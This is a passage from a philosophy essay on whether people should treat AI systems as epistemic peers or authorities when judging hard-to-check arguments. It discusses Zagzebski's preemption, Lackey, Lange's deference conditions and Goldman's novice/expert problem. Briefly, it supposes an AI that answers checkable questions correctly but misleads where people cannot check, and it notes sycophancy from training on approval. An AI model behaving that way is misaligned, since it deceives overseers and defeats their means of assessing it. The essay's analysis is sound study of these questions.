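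How much this matters depends on how the reviewer uses the reasons. The reviewer can check whether the twenty tests were independent, and the objection is equally good even if the system reached its verdict in some other way. But if the reviewer accepts the objection and can't decide how serious it is, they may want to rely on the system's judgment of that, and then it matters what produced the judgment.

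I also doubt that being a peer requires disclosure. Murcia Carbonell mentions a rival view that two people need full disclosure to have a genuine disagreement, but not to be peers. He rejects it because he thinks a peer must show how its abilities led to the particular belief in question. King's example of two peers who have never heard of each other seems to count against him, since they are equally well placed to judge even though they have disclosed nothing to each other. Disclosure helps people find out whether someone is a peer, but it doesn't make someone a peer.

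### Answering for a claim

When people tell each other things, they take some responsibility for being right. Murcia Carbonell argues that AI systems never assert anything, because asserting a claim commits the speaker to knowing it, or at least to believing it or having good grounds for it. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, finds that most theories of testimony (telling someone something) similarly require the speaker to intend to tell the hearer something, be open to criticism for it and be the kind of thing that can be trusted. Elizabeth Fricker therefore classes recorded train announcements as fake testimony. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a related view of science, in which trust is possible only between agents who can answer for their actions.

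An AI system can't answer for its verdict as the reviewer can, since it has no job to lose and can't apologise meaningfully. But this doesn't obviously affect how well placed it is to judge an argument. Hume can no longer answer for his claims either, and a retired engineer with nothing at stake might read the four pages as well as the reviewer.

Bell lists exposure to the consequences of one's judgments among the human characteristics that AI systems lack. A reviewer who could be dismissed for approving a dangerous model has a reason to read carefully. But if accountability matters because it makes people's judgment more reliable, an AI system might be reliable for other reasons. The company does need a person to answer for the release. That restricts which decisions it can hand over to an AI system, but it doesn't show that the system is worse at judging arguments.

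### From a thermometer to a language model

A thermometer, a chess engine and a language model that gives reasons differ in the support they provide for their outputs. A thermometer gives only a reading, such as 19 degrees. People rely on it because they know roughly how temperature affects the reading and can compare it with other thermometers.

A chess engine, a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves, can in a limited sense defend its recommendations without asserting anything. If you doubt a move, you can try the reply that seems to refute it, and the engine will show what it would play next. You can also judge an engine by its results, since better engines win more games. A grandmaster would be making a mistake to ignore a strong engine's warning because the engine has no beliefs.

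The language model can give reasons on almost any subject and respond to objections. At least outwardly, it comes closer than the chess engine to meeting what the argument against peerhood requires of a peer. But the checks that made the thermometer and the chess engine trustworthy are missing when a claim is hard to check. The reviewer has no second instrument to measure whether the four pages are sound, and no game result to settle it. So a language model can look far more like a colleague than a chess engine does, while people have much less evidence that it is right. Its fluency also adds a risk that a thermometer doesn't pose, because well-written reasons can persuade someone to accept a wrong verdict.

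Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, treats AI systems in research as measuring instruments that learn, without attributing any strong form of agency to them. That description suits a system that estimates a quantity from data, but it fits less well when a system objects to an inference, because the reviewer can reply to the objection.

### Instrument, testifier or something else

Freiman thinks that existing categories miss what is special about conversational AI. Philosophers who study beliefs based on instruments ask whether the instrument and the user's senses are reliable. When you see a green light on a phone charger and conclude that the battery is full, they examine the light, your eyesight and the causes linking the light to the battery. They pay little attention to the content of sentences because the charger doesn't produce any. Testimony consists of sentences, but most philosophers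 assume that it comes from a person with intentions and responsibilities.

He therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based belief", for beliefs people get from sentences with a non-human source. He considers treating the output as group testimony from everyone whose writing went into the training data, but those writers never intended to tell the user anything, and this view would draw attention away from the companies and engineers responsible for the product. Some philosophers would rather widen the idea of testimony. In *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, Weng Hong (2026) defends the possibility of AI testimony and argues that "quasi-testimony", another of Freiman's terms, is unnecessary.

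Would either choice help the reviewer? Bell doubts that new categories help much with questions like this one. Calling the reviewer's new belief technology-based doesn't tell them how confident to be, and neither does calling it testimony. Bell proposes to keep the old vocabulary and treat AI systems *as if* they were human testifiers, in the way that a scientist reasons about one thing by using another as a model. He adapts three conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse:

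- the human and the AI system share some observable properties;
- in the human case, those properties cause or explain the further property of interest;
- no known difference between the two would break that connection.

When people choose between human experts, they consider track records and bias because these bear on which expert is more likely to be right. AI systems also have track records, and their training can leave things out in ways that resemble bias. Whether a track record is informative doesn't seem to depend on having intentions, so Bell thinks people can use the same approach to choose between two AI systems that give conflicting advice.

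The imagined human doesn't have to be typical. For a medical system with a flat manner, Bell suggests imagining a nurse or physician who lacks the usual emotional responses. The reviewer might imagine a colleague who has read almost everything, has never run an experiment and has spent years being praised for pleasing answers. The reviewer would have good reason to consider that colleague's objections but give less weight to their compliments. Bell accepts that the method works poorly for questions about a system's internal make-up, such as which kinds of training make its outputs worth believing, so the reviewer still needs other evidence for those.

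Bell discusses an argument by the philosopher Amber Ross, who points out that laypeople often can't follow an expert's reasoning but are still justified in deferring to the expert. If opacity doesn't rule out deference to people, perhaps it doesn't rule out deference to AI systems. Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, disputes arguments of this kind, particularly the idea that experts and AI systems are entitled to the same blind trust because both are opaque. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to prove only that an AI system can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

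Majszak and Sartori seem right that the categories can overlap. A hospital could test a system on thousands of scans with known diagnoses, as it would test an instrument, and then ask it to explain a particular verdict, as it would ask a specialist. But the comparison with laypeople doesn't fit the reviewer well. Under the conditions Ross adapts, a layperson who defers to an expert hasn't done the reasoning, couldn't do it and can't assess the evidence, whereas the reviewer has read the four pages and reached a verdict. Even if Ross is right about laypeople, her argument doesn't show that the reviewer may defer to a system whose reasoning they can't follow.

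Hirmiz (2024), in *The epistemic role of AI decision support systems*, classes systems that advise doctors as "epistemic nudges" rather than epistemic superiors, inferiors or peers. She uses this category to address how a doctor should handle a disagreement with the system, and who is responsible if its use harms a patient. In ordinary usage, a nudge influences someone's decision without taking it away from them. If the term is read that way, a disagreement would give the doctor a reason to look at the case again, and the doctor would remain responsible for the decision.

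The problem is harder if, after a second look, the doctor still sees no tumour and the system still indicates one. How confident the doctor should now be depends on which of them is more likely to be wrong in such cases. Even if no one calls the system a superior, inferior or peer, its chance of being right is still higher than, lower than or about the same as the doctor's.

### What the two definitions require

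Elga's definition requires only that comparison of chances. The system has to give a verdict that can be right or wrong, but it doesn't have to believe the verdict, understand the reasons for it, defend it or be accountable for it.

An unwelcome consequence of defining peers by reliability alone is that even a thermometer can be one. You might guess the temperature as accurately as a cheap thermometer hanging in the sun. Bell objects to a similarly broad definition of epistemic authority, proposed by Rico Hauswald, because it would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age. "Authority" may well suggest more than reliability, and so may "peer". But if the thermometer is as likely to be wrong as you are, you have as much reason to doubt yourself as to doubt the thermometer, even if you'd never call it your peer in conversation.

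The requirements about inner states are harder to avoid on Kelly's definition. Familiarity with an argument presumably involves understanding it, and if a virtue such as thoughtfulness is a quality of a mind, a system without a mind can't have it. Someone could reply that a virtue is whatever regularly leads to true verdicts. Murcia Carbonell grants AI systems equal skill on a similar basis. This reply would bring Kelly's definition much closer to Elga's. Kelly doesn't require a peer to defend claims or answer for them, although Gutting's original list of virtues includes honesty, which is hard to attribute to something that has no beliefs.

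Even on Elga's definition, how a system works can be evidence about how often it is right. This evidence matters little for a chess engine, because people can look at its results. For hard-to-check claims there are few results, so the reviewer's estimate has to depend partly on how they think the system works. If Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right, the reviewer should expect it to do worst where the plausible verdict differs from the correct one, for example on a well-written argument with a subtle flaw. But if the system can follow an argument step by step, its verdict might be most useful in those same cases.

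## Epistemic authority and when to defer to it

Suppose the AI system is a much better judge of arguments like the one in the four pages than the reviewer. Philosophers call such a judge an epistemic authority. Treating someone as an authority means giving special weight to what they think, but philosophers disagree about whether the reviewer's own reading of the pages should then count for anything.

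### Authorities and experts

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes authorities from experts. An expert has to pass an absolute threshold. On Alvin Goldman's definition, which Jäger quotes, experts have more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and a very large number of true ones. Authority is relative to a person, so a grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being much of an expert on fish.

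On Jäger's fullest definition, A is a recognised epistemic authority for S, in a given domain and at a given time, if and only if S correctly believes that

- A is able and prepared to help S reach some epistemic goal there, such as true belief or understanding, and
- A is able to do so because A is in a substantially better position than S with respect to that goal.

By this definition, an ichthyologist who can't or won't explain anything to a child is an expert but not an authority for that child. The word "substantially" rules out small differences. Jäger says we wouldn't normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The definition refers to a time because a doctor can lose her knowledge of her subject, or her patient can go to medical school.

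Jäger calls A a de facto authority if A is in the better position, whatever S thinks. The AI system could be a de facto authority for the reviewer without the reviewer knowing it. It could also become a recognised authority through the reviewer's lucky guess, since the definition of recognised authority requires the reviewer's belief to be true but not well grounded. A reviewer who has guessed right still has no good reason to defer, so we can't use the definition to decide when reviewers should defer.

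### Preemption

The most demanding answer to that question comes from Linda Zagzebski, who adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Her preemption thesis, as Jäger quotes it, is that an authority's belief gives me a reason to share it, and that this reason "replaces my other reasons" instead of adding to them. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2017) explains this with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the law requires it. She knows she is late for work, but she doesn't weigh that or the price of a ticket in deciding to stop.

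Jäger extends the thesis to credences. If the reviewer has a credence of 0.8 that the argument is sound and the authority has a credence of 0.1, the reviewer should move to 0.1, and should hold that credence only because the authority does. Zagzebski's view that the authority's opinion replaces the reviewer's own assessment of the argument is nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's advice that a good argument makes the expert's opinion redundant.

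Her main support is Raz's track-record argument. Suppose an authority answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A layperson who copies every answer also gets 900 right. Now suppose the layperson overrides the authority on 50 questions. Exactly one of them is right on each of those, so if the layperson is right on 20, the authority was right on the other 30. The layperson gains 20 correct answers, loses 30 and ends at 890. A layperson who is right on 30 of the 50 ends at 910. For n overrides, of which a proportion q are right,

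layperson's score = 900 + n(2q − 1).

So overriding pays only if you are right more than half the time when you do it.

That is harder than it sounds. Suppose the layperson alone would get 700 of the 1,000 right, and that their mistakes are independent of the authority's. The two would disagree on about 340 questions, and the layperson would be right on only 70 of those, or about 21%. If the layperson kept their own answers on 50 of the disagreements, picked at random, and deferred on the rest, they would get about 871 right.

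But people override an authority where they feel surest of their own answer, not at random, and they may be much more accurate there. So Raz needn't be right that someone who gives the authority's view extra weight, but still sometimes goes against it, will make mistakes in those remaining cases at the same rate as before, above the authority's. Suppose the authority is right 90% of the time, and the layperson is 95% sure of an answer and really is right 95% of the time when that sure. If the authority does no better than usual on those questions, the odds are 19 to 9 that the layperson is right when the two disagree, or about 68%. The layperson should override the authority only when their confidence is above 90%.

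A layperson who weighs the two opinions correctly therefore scores at least as well, on average, as one who preempts. The track-record argument counts only against weighing them badly, which is easy to do. If the layperson feels 95% sure but is right only 80% of the time in such cases, they will be right in about 31% of the disagreements, and overriding the authority will lower their average score.

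Zagzebski also cites experiments, retold by Lackey, in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. Humans choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes. The rats' strategy is better here, but the humans had no evidence about which flashes would be red, and someone who has read a disputed argument usually has some evidence about whether it is right.

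Lackey further objects that even if I ought to follow the authority every time, I could do so because its opinion always outweighs my reasons rather than replacing them, and my score would be the same. She also thinks some policies beat constant deference, such as following the authority except when I am certain that it is wrong. Whether that policy does better depends on how often I am right when I am certain. A layperson who is certain 50 times and right in 20 of those cases still ends at 890.

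Preemption is most attractive when you have reason to distrust your own weighing of the evidence. Lackey imagines knowing that she is bad at noticing sexist remarks and that a colleague is excellent at it. If she treated the colleague's opinion as one more piece of evidence, she would be weighing it with the faculty she has reason to distrust. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the release is in a similar position. They might do better to accept a verdict of "flawed" than to reconsider it, since reconsidering could well lead them back to "sound".

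### What goes wrong with replacing your reasons

An authority may not know about good reasons that a novice has. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculations, he decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another way. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane and took off. Bocheński followed, but Jäger thinks the story suggests that Bocheński had good reasons for his plan and that the instructor hadn't known them.

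Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann reply to such cases by agreeing that the layperson may rely on their own eyes, but saying that the question has then left the astronomer's domain of authority. Jäger objects that the question would also leave her domain if the layperson saw the comet, so she would lose her authority by being right. His objection seems correct to me, though it matters less for hard-to-check claims, which nobody can check just by looking.

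Preemptionists also worry about double counting. If your doctor diagnosed you partly from your cough, you shouldn't raise your confidence in the diagnosis again because of the cough. Jäger answers that "I have a cough" and "my doctor believes this partly because of my cough" are different reasons, which may be added together. They are different, but the cough should add to your confidence only if it makes the diagnosis more likely once you know what the doctor concluded from it, and it doesn't if she gave it the right weight. So the reviewer should ask what evidence the AI system had. It had the four pages, but presumably not the reviewer's memory of how the company ran its tests.

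Authorities can also be corrupt. Lackey points out that someone brought up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's leaders are the best guides to the truth, because the group shaped the beliefs behind that judgment. Zagzebski's standard would then allow that person to treat the leaders as authorities. Jäger replies that such leaders aren't in a better position to know anything, so they aren't authorities on his definition. He concedes that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong leaders.

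Zagzebski allows people to drop an authority who says something outrageous. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you may trust your belief that the dose is excessive more than your belief in her authority. Lackey doubts that a preemptionist can say this, because the order looks outrageous only in light of everything else you know about pills, which you were supposed to have set aside. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) treats the tension between using evidence to pick out authorities and then believing them on their authority as a challenge for laypeople. A preemptionist could say that evidence is used only to pick out the authority, but then it would be hard to notice if the authority later went wrong.

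The remaining objection is that preemption requires you to set aside your own grounds, even when they are good. Suppose the reviewer correctly thinks the argument is flawed because its twenty tests are too similar, and then learns that an authority also thinks it is flawed. Under preemption, the reviewer should now base the belief on the authority's say-so instead of on the similarity of the tests. Jäger thinks this looks like a step backwards. Lackey adds that if you later lose faith in the authority, you may have little left to base your beliefs on, because you had no reason to collect evidence or think about the subject.

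Jäger distinguishes critics who think preemption is never right from moderate ones who accept it in some cases, for example when a layperson is clueless and knows the authority to be highly reliable. The moderates seem right. If you have no view of your own and the authority is right nine times in ten, you have nothing to weigh against their judgment. But the reviewer isn't clueless and doesn't know how reliable the AI system is.

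### The expert as adviser

Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, whose testimony is always evidence to weigh with the rest. Her model is the expert witness. Jurors often hear one expert for each side and have to decide on everything they have heard. Nobody tells them that a pathologist's opinion replaces their other reasons, and there would be little need for a jury if it did.

An adviser has to be able to answer questions. Lackey describes Matilda, an oncologist who was away when a patient's scans came in. A competent colleague looked at them but had time to tell her only that the patient had pancreatic cancer. Matilda may now know the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't flatly announce it to the patient as his specialist, because she couldn't answer questions about the reasons for it. If an AI system returned only "flawed", the reviewer would likewise be unable to answer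 the company board's questions about why.

The adviser model has an advantage when nobody can tell who is right. Lackey says that we can still tell who explains things clearly, listens to our concerns and keeps an open mind, and choose advisers accordingly. Jäger describes a related figure, the "Socratic authority", who, like Plato's Socrates, may not know the answer but can help others understand a question by showing them new reasons and how their existing ones fit in. If an AI system raised six objections to the four pages and the reviewer then saw that two were good, it would have helped in this way even if its overall verdict deserved no trust.

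I think this advantage is smaller than it looks for a hard-to-check claim. Lackey accepts that an adviser must also have some reliability, and an adviser can explain things clearly without being reliable. Developers can train a model to be patient, attentive and easy to follow by rewarding answers that people like, but this doesn't guarantee good judgment on arguments that those people can't check. So the reviewer will still have trouble finding a reliable adviser, even though a helpful one is fairly easy to find.

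### Artificial authorities

Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that the standard account of epistemic authority should accommodate large language models. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out the argument Hauswald had to address. An authority knows or understands much more than a novice, knowing and understanding require states such as belief, and language models have no such states. Yet people relate to these models in several ways that resemble how novices relate to authorities. One could respond by denying that the models are authorities, by accepting that they have beliefs, or by changing the account of authority.

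Hauswald proposes a revised account, on which you defer to a language model when you take its output as an indicator of truth strong enough for you to adopt the attitude it suggests. The output is suitable for this if it is reliably related to the truth. This avoids the dispute about beliefs but doesn't solve the reviewer's problem, because nobody has been able to establish whether the verdicts are reliably related to the truth. Bell's doubts about new categories extend to revisions like Hauswald's.

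One of Mizrahi's two arguments against treating language models as authorities is that, if they are "bullshit machines", they don't deserve the respect due to an authority. Philosophers usually use "bullshit" to mean talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Hauswald's reply, "Why Shouldn't There be Reliable 'Bullshit Machines'?", appeared in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in early 2026.

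A quiz contestant who cares only about applause could become very reliable if the audience applauds only correct answers, but would learn to sound right if the audience applauded whatever sounded right. So Mizrahi's argument, like the earlier worry about plausible wording, applies much more strongly to arguments like the four pages than to problems with known solutions.

His other argument is that language models can't take responsibility for what they output. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) similarly holds that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. A developer could accept responsibility for its system's verdicts. For a medical scanner, this would be a real risk, since a patient with a missed tumour will eventually come back. The developer risks much less with a verdict on a hard-to-check argument, because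 hardly anyone will be able to show that the verdict was wrong.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine deny in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems can be experts. On their view, an AI system can hold only "weak authority in certain contexts", according to the *New Publication* notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. They would rather apply both terms to the hybrid agent that a person can form with an AI system by successfully making it part of their own thinking. The company's board may well be right to see the reviewer and the AI system this way, since it receives a recommendation from the two together. But this view doesn't settle what the reviewer should do when they and the AI system disagree about whether the argument is sound.

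### Lange's conditions

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) starts from Jäger's definition and accepts that some AI systems may qualify as authorities. He acknowledges that preemption is even more tempting with AI than with human experts, because some narrow systems make fewer errors than specialists and don't get tired or worry about their careers. But he argues that AI also strengthens the objections to preemption.

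People who know a system has an excellent record may assume it has already taken their own reasons into account, even though it had no access to them. A system can also shape what its users see and believe, so that they can no longer tell when it misleads them. Lange adds that AI systems don't show the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that reveal a human expert's failures. And if a doctor drops her own reasoning in favour of an output with no explanation, she has no other reasoning to replace it.

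Lange's description fits a scan classifier better than a language model, which can write out reasons and express doubts, though these may not help a reviewer much. A colleague's hesitation is useful to a reviewer because it usually means the colleague is unsure. If a model isn't wrong more often when it expresses doubt, its doubts could mislead the reviewer more than silence would.

In place of preemption, Lange proposes a total evidence view of deference, on which the output is one weighty reason that the user combines with their own. He turns this into a rule. The user should withhold or revisit deference if any of these conditions holds:

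- **Domain mismatch:** the claim lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- **Reliability undermining:** there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. This last step fits poorly with the view it is meant to express, because a user who finds that no condition holds does just what a preemptionist would do. If a condition does hold, the rule doesn't specify how much weight the output keeps. The rule looks more like Lackey's policy of following an authority with exceptions than like a way of combining reasons.

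One benefit Lange claims for his account is that it keeps specialists in practice, because they have to look out for the four conditions. Specialists who always defer may lose the ability to notice when the system is wrong. He counts this benefit as a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. The benefit is plausible, but he offers no evidence that looking out for exceptions is enough practice. A radiologist who defers on 950 scans out of 1,000 reads few of them herself. Writing down her own opinion of each scan before seeing the system's would probably help more.

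The reviewer could do the same with arguments. But the radiologist eventually finds out which tumours were real, and a reviewer of hard-to-check arguments mostly doesn't, so it is less clear that practice would keep the reviewer's judgment good. Either way, the danger of losing skill is a reason to choose one working habit over another and has no bearing on whether this particular argument is sound.

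### The conditions and the four pages

The novel-evidence condition is the most useful one for the reviewer. Suppose they know that the company ran thirty tests and reported only twenty. The AI system can't have considered this if nobody told it. Lange suggests giving the system the new information and asking again, which Bocheński's instructor didn't allow. If the verdict changes, the reviewer should still read the new reasons, because the system might have changed its answer only because it was pressed. The condition also needs a limit, because an experienced reviewer will nearly always have some impression that the system wasn't given. If every such impression counted, they would hardly ever defer to anyone. A better test would be whether the missing reason would change a good judge's verdict.

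In this example, the reviewer's extra evidence counts against the argument, which the AI system already thinks is flawed. Under the condition, the reviewer should not defer to the system's verdict, even though that evidence supports it. This can't be what Lange wants. The problem arises because the rule is stated in terms of whether to defer, while the reviewer needs a credence.

The condition about conflicting authorities becomes harder to meet as the reviewer consults more judges. Suppose the AI system is right and the reviewer consults four other judges, each of whom is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently. At least one of the four will disagree with the correct verdict about 34% of the time. Read literally, the condition would then rule out deferring to a verdict that three of the four might support. It also applies only to "comparably reliable" judges, so the reviewer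 must already have some idea of how reliable each of them is.

The reviewer can look for some signs of unreliability without knowing whether the argument is sound. Lange mentions that language models' answers to multiple-choice questions can vary with the order of the options. If the system's verdict changes when the reviewer asks "flawed or sound?" instead of "sound or flawed?", or when the reviewer claims to have written the four pages, the verdict is unreliable. Recurring errors of judgment are harder to find, because somebody has to recognise them as errors. A system that consistently gave too much weight to test results would pass all these checks, and a reviewer with the same habit would not notice the error.

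Domain mismatch is the most serious difficulty. People validate a system in a domain by comparing its verdicts with correct answers, as a hospital does with scans of patients whose diagnoses it later confirmed. Lange thinks that few current systems easily qualify as authorities, and he includes medical imaging systems that have gone through rigorous clinical validation in a well-defined domain among those that come close. Nobody has a set of arguments about untested behaviour for which the correct verdicts are known. Taken strictly, the domain mismatch condition therefore holds for the four pages and for any claim that stays hard to check, so the reviewer should withhold deference from the AI system however good a judge it is.

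The company could define the domain more broadly. It might validate the system on arguments about how models would behave in tests that researchers had not yet run, and then treat the four pages as part of the same domain. But it is unclear whether they belong there, because inferences from one set of tests to the next may be much easier to judge than inferences from tests to behaviour everywhere else. A human expert on untested behaviour would fail the condition for the same reason, so the system's failure does not give the reviewer grounds to prefer a colleague's opinion or their own.

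## Establishing an AI system's reliability when answers cannot be checked

Suppose the company's board receives both verdicts on the four pages, "sound" from the reviewer and "flawed" from the AI system. The board members can't judge the argument themselves, and nobody has validated the AI system on arguments of this kind. The board needs another way to tell which of the two is more likely to be right.

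In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/2-expert problem. The novice either has no opinion on the question or doesn't trust her opinion enough to decide between the two experts. Goldman compares her to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and how good their eyesight is. He asks whether novices can find similar evidence about experts whose skill is intellectual, and lists five possible sources: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals, evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

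The board members could instead study the question themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls that approach extremely unpromising, because experts' training gives them a significant edge. The reviewer knows more than the board but, as Elga's horse-race example showed, can't rate the AI system using only their own judgment of who was right in past disagreements.

### The experts' arguments

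According to Goldman, an argument can help a novice directly or indirectly. It helps directly if the novice can see that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. This rarely works, because many premises are "esoteric", meaning the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The board members can confirm that the company ran twenty tests, but not that the tests support a prediction about untested situations.

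A novice can learn something indirectly from how experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the novice has some reason to think that the first knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth answers are a weaker sign of knowledge, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

The board can learn almost nothing from how quickly and smoothly a language model answers objections, because it can produce a fluent reply to any objection within seconds. Even answering every objection is weak evidence that its verdict is right. The board could test how weak by asking a second copy of the system to defend the opposite verdict. If the copy defends "sound" as well as the original defends "flawed", the original's defense gives the board no reason to believe the argument is flawed.

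### Agreement from other judges

The board might ask four more AI systems and find that they all say "flawed". Goldman explains why this could add nothing. Suppose a guru has followers who believe whatever he believes. A follower's agreement isn't further evidence for the guru's opinion, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. If X already believes a claim H, then Y's agreement adds support for H only if

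P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Y's agreement with X can be worthless even if Y doesn't always copy X. If Y agrees with X 40% of the time whether X is right or wrong, its agreement adds no evidence that X is right.

Copies of one AI system are much like the guru's followers. Asking the same system again can't correct a mistake that every copy makes. Systems from different developers may be more independent, though they have probably learned from many of the same texts.

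Goldman describes two ways that Y's agreement with X can be informative. Y might have reached the conclusion separately, for example by running a different experiment. Or Y might have heard X's reasons, looked for problems that X hadn't considered, and still found the reasons sound. The board could therefore give another system the objection to the four pages, without saying who made it, and ask for the best reply. If that system then agreed with the objection, its agreement would count for more than four repetitions of "flawed", provided it would probably have noticed a bad objection.

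### Agreement with human raters

Goldman treats appraisals and credentials as another kind of agreement. Established experts certify newcomers who have mastered the methods and believe the basic claims that the experts accept. Benchmarks that compare AI systems' verdicts with those of human raters are similar.

A high score on such a benchmark can mislead. Suppose human raters are right about 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions and an AI system is right about 90%, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

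rate of agreement = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

So the system scores 74%. Another system that copies all the raters' answers, including their mistakes, scores 100%, although it is right only 80% of the time. The benchmark therefore ranks the less accurate system higher. Of every 100 answers from the more accurate system, the benchmark marks 26 wrong, but in 18 of those the system was right and the raters were wrong.

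A perfect judge would score 80% on this benchmark. Any system that scores higher must share some of the raters' mistakes. The score is still useful for spotting very poor judges, since a system that guesses will score about 50%. But once AI systems are about as good as the raters, a rising score might mean better judgment or closer imitation of the raters. The largest part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index has this weakness.

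People often don't know how reliable the raters are either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. If each decision had a right answer, one committee was wrong every time they disagreed, so their average reliability was at most about 87.5%. It could have been much lower, because both might have been wrong on many of the papers they agreed on.

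Inconsistency similarly limits how reliable an AI system can be. If its verdict changes on 20% of arguments when the reviewer reverses the order of the options, its average reliability across the two orders can't be above 90%. Passing this kind of check doesn't show that a system is reliable, because a system that called every argument flawed would be perfectly consistent.

With three judges, it is possible to estimate reliability without knowing any answers, but only under strong assumptions. Suppose that each judge does better than chance and is equally reliable on sound and flawed arguments, and that their errors are independent. Write a₁₂ for the rate at which judges 1 and 2 agree, and so on. Then the reliability r₁ of judge 1 satisfies

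(2r₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the AI system agrees with the reviewer on 74% of past arguments and with a second AI system on 66%, while the reviewer and the second system agree on 62%. The formula then gives a reliability of 90% for the AI system and 80% for the reviewer. If the two AI systems share some mistakes and so agree on 72% of the arguments, the formula gives about 97% for the AI system and 76% for the reviewer, although neither's reliability has changed. The board would trust the AI system more because another system made the same mistakes.

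### Interests and biases

A novice can often get information about interests more easily. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows who paid for a study can take this into account without knowing any pharmacology.

The board can consider the reviewer's bonus in the same way. The AI system has no bonus, but its developer has commercial interests and decided what to reward in training. If the developer rewarded answers that users liked, the system may lean towards the verdict the user seems to want.

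Goldman thinks a bias is harder for novices to detect when a whole field shares it, because the experts will confirm each other's opinions. Human raters could pass such a bias on to every AI system that learns from their ratings. When a developer uses its own models to grade its models' work, the graders may share the mistakes they are meant to catch, and the developer has an interest in the result. The grades may still help the developer compare two versions of a model, but they give outsiders weak evidence of how good either version is.

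### Track records and carry-over

Goldman says a track record may be the novice's best evidence. A statement that only experts can assess today may become easy for anyone to assess later. In 2001, hardly anyone could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day people there will be able to see for themselves. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can conclude that this person knows something, without learning any astronomy.

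An AI system can build a track record by predicting the results of experiments that nobody has yet run. But a record on checkable questions gives little evidence of reliability on hard-to-check ones unless the skill carries over. Mistakes in the answer key are a smaller problem. If 10% of a key is wrong, a perfect system scores 90%, and a system that scores 95% has learned some of the key's mistakes.

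Suppose an AI system is right on 95% of checkable questions. If its skill carries over, it will also be right on 95% of hard-to-check questions, and if not, it will do no better than chance. Let p be the probability that the skill carries over. The system's expected reliability is higher than that of a human who is right 75% of the time if

0.95p + 0.5(1 − p) > 0.75,

which means that p must be above about 56%. Raising the system's score on checkable questions from 95% to 100% lowers this threshold only to 50%. Someone who is unsure whether to trust the system therefore learns more from evidence about carry-over than from another few points on a benchmark.

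The threshold also depends on the other numbers. If a system whose skill doesn't carry over tends to accept well-written bad arguments, it might be right only 30% of the time, and p would have to be above 69%. The human's 75% is no better established than the AI system's figure. If the human is really right only 60% of the time and the AI system's original figures hold, p only has to be above 22%. In practice skill can carry over partly, and the decision then depends on how much of it the board should expect to remain.

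If a system had reason to mislead people, its past performance would be no evidence that its uncheckable answers were reliable, because it could answer every question correctly except those people can't check.

### Testing research judgment

One way to estimate carry-over is to test a system on tasks that are as similar as possible to hard-to-check ones but for which somebody has an answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests two kinds. The first is tasks that experts can supervise but non-experts can't, where researchers can test whether using an AI system brings non-experts closer to the experts' verdicts. The second is research problems that people solved after the system's training cutoff.

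Kirgis and colleagues tried something close to this, which they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two research papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when data has changed in ways that could make a model's predictions unreliable. For each question, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and access to specialised processors. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

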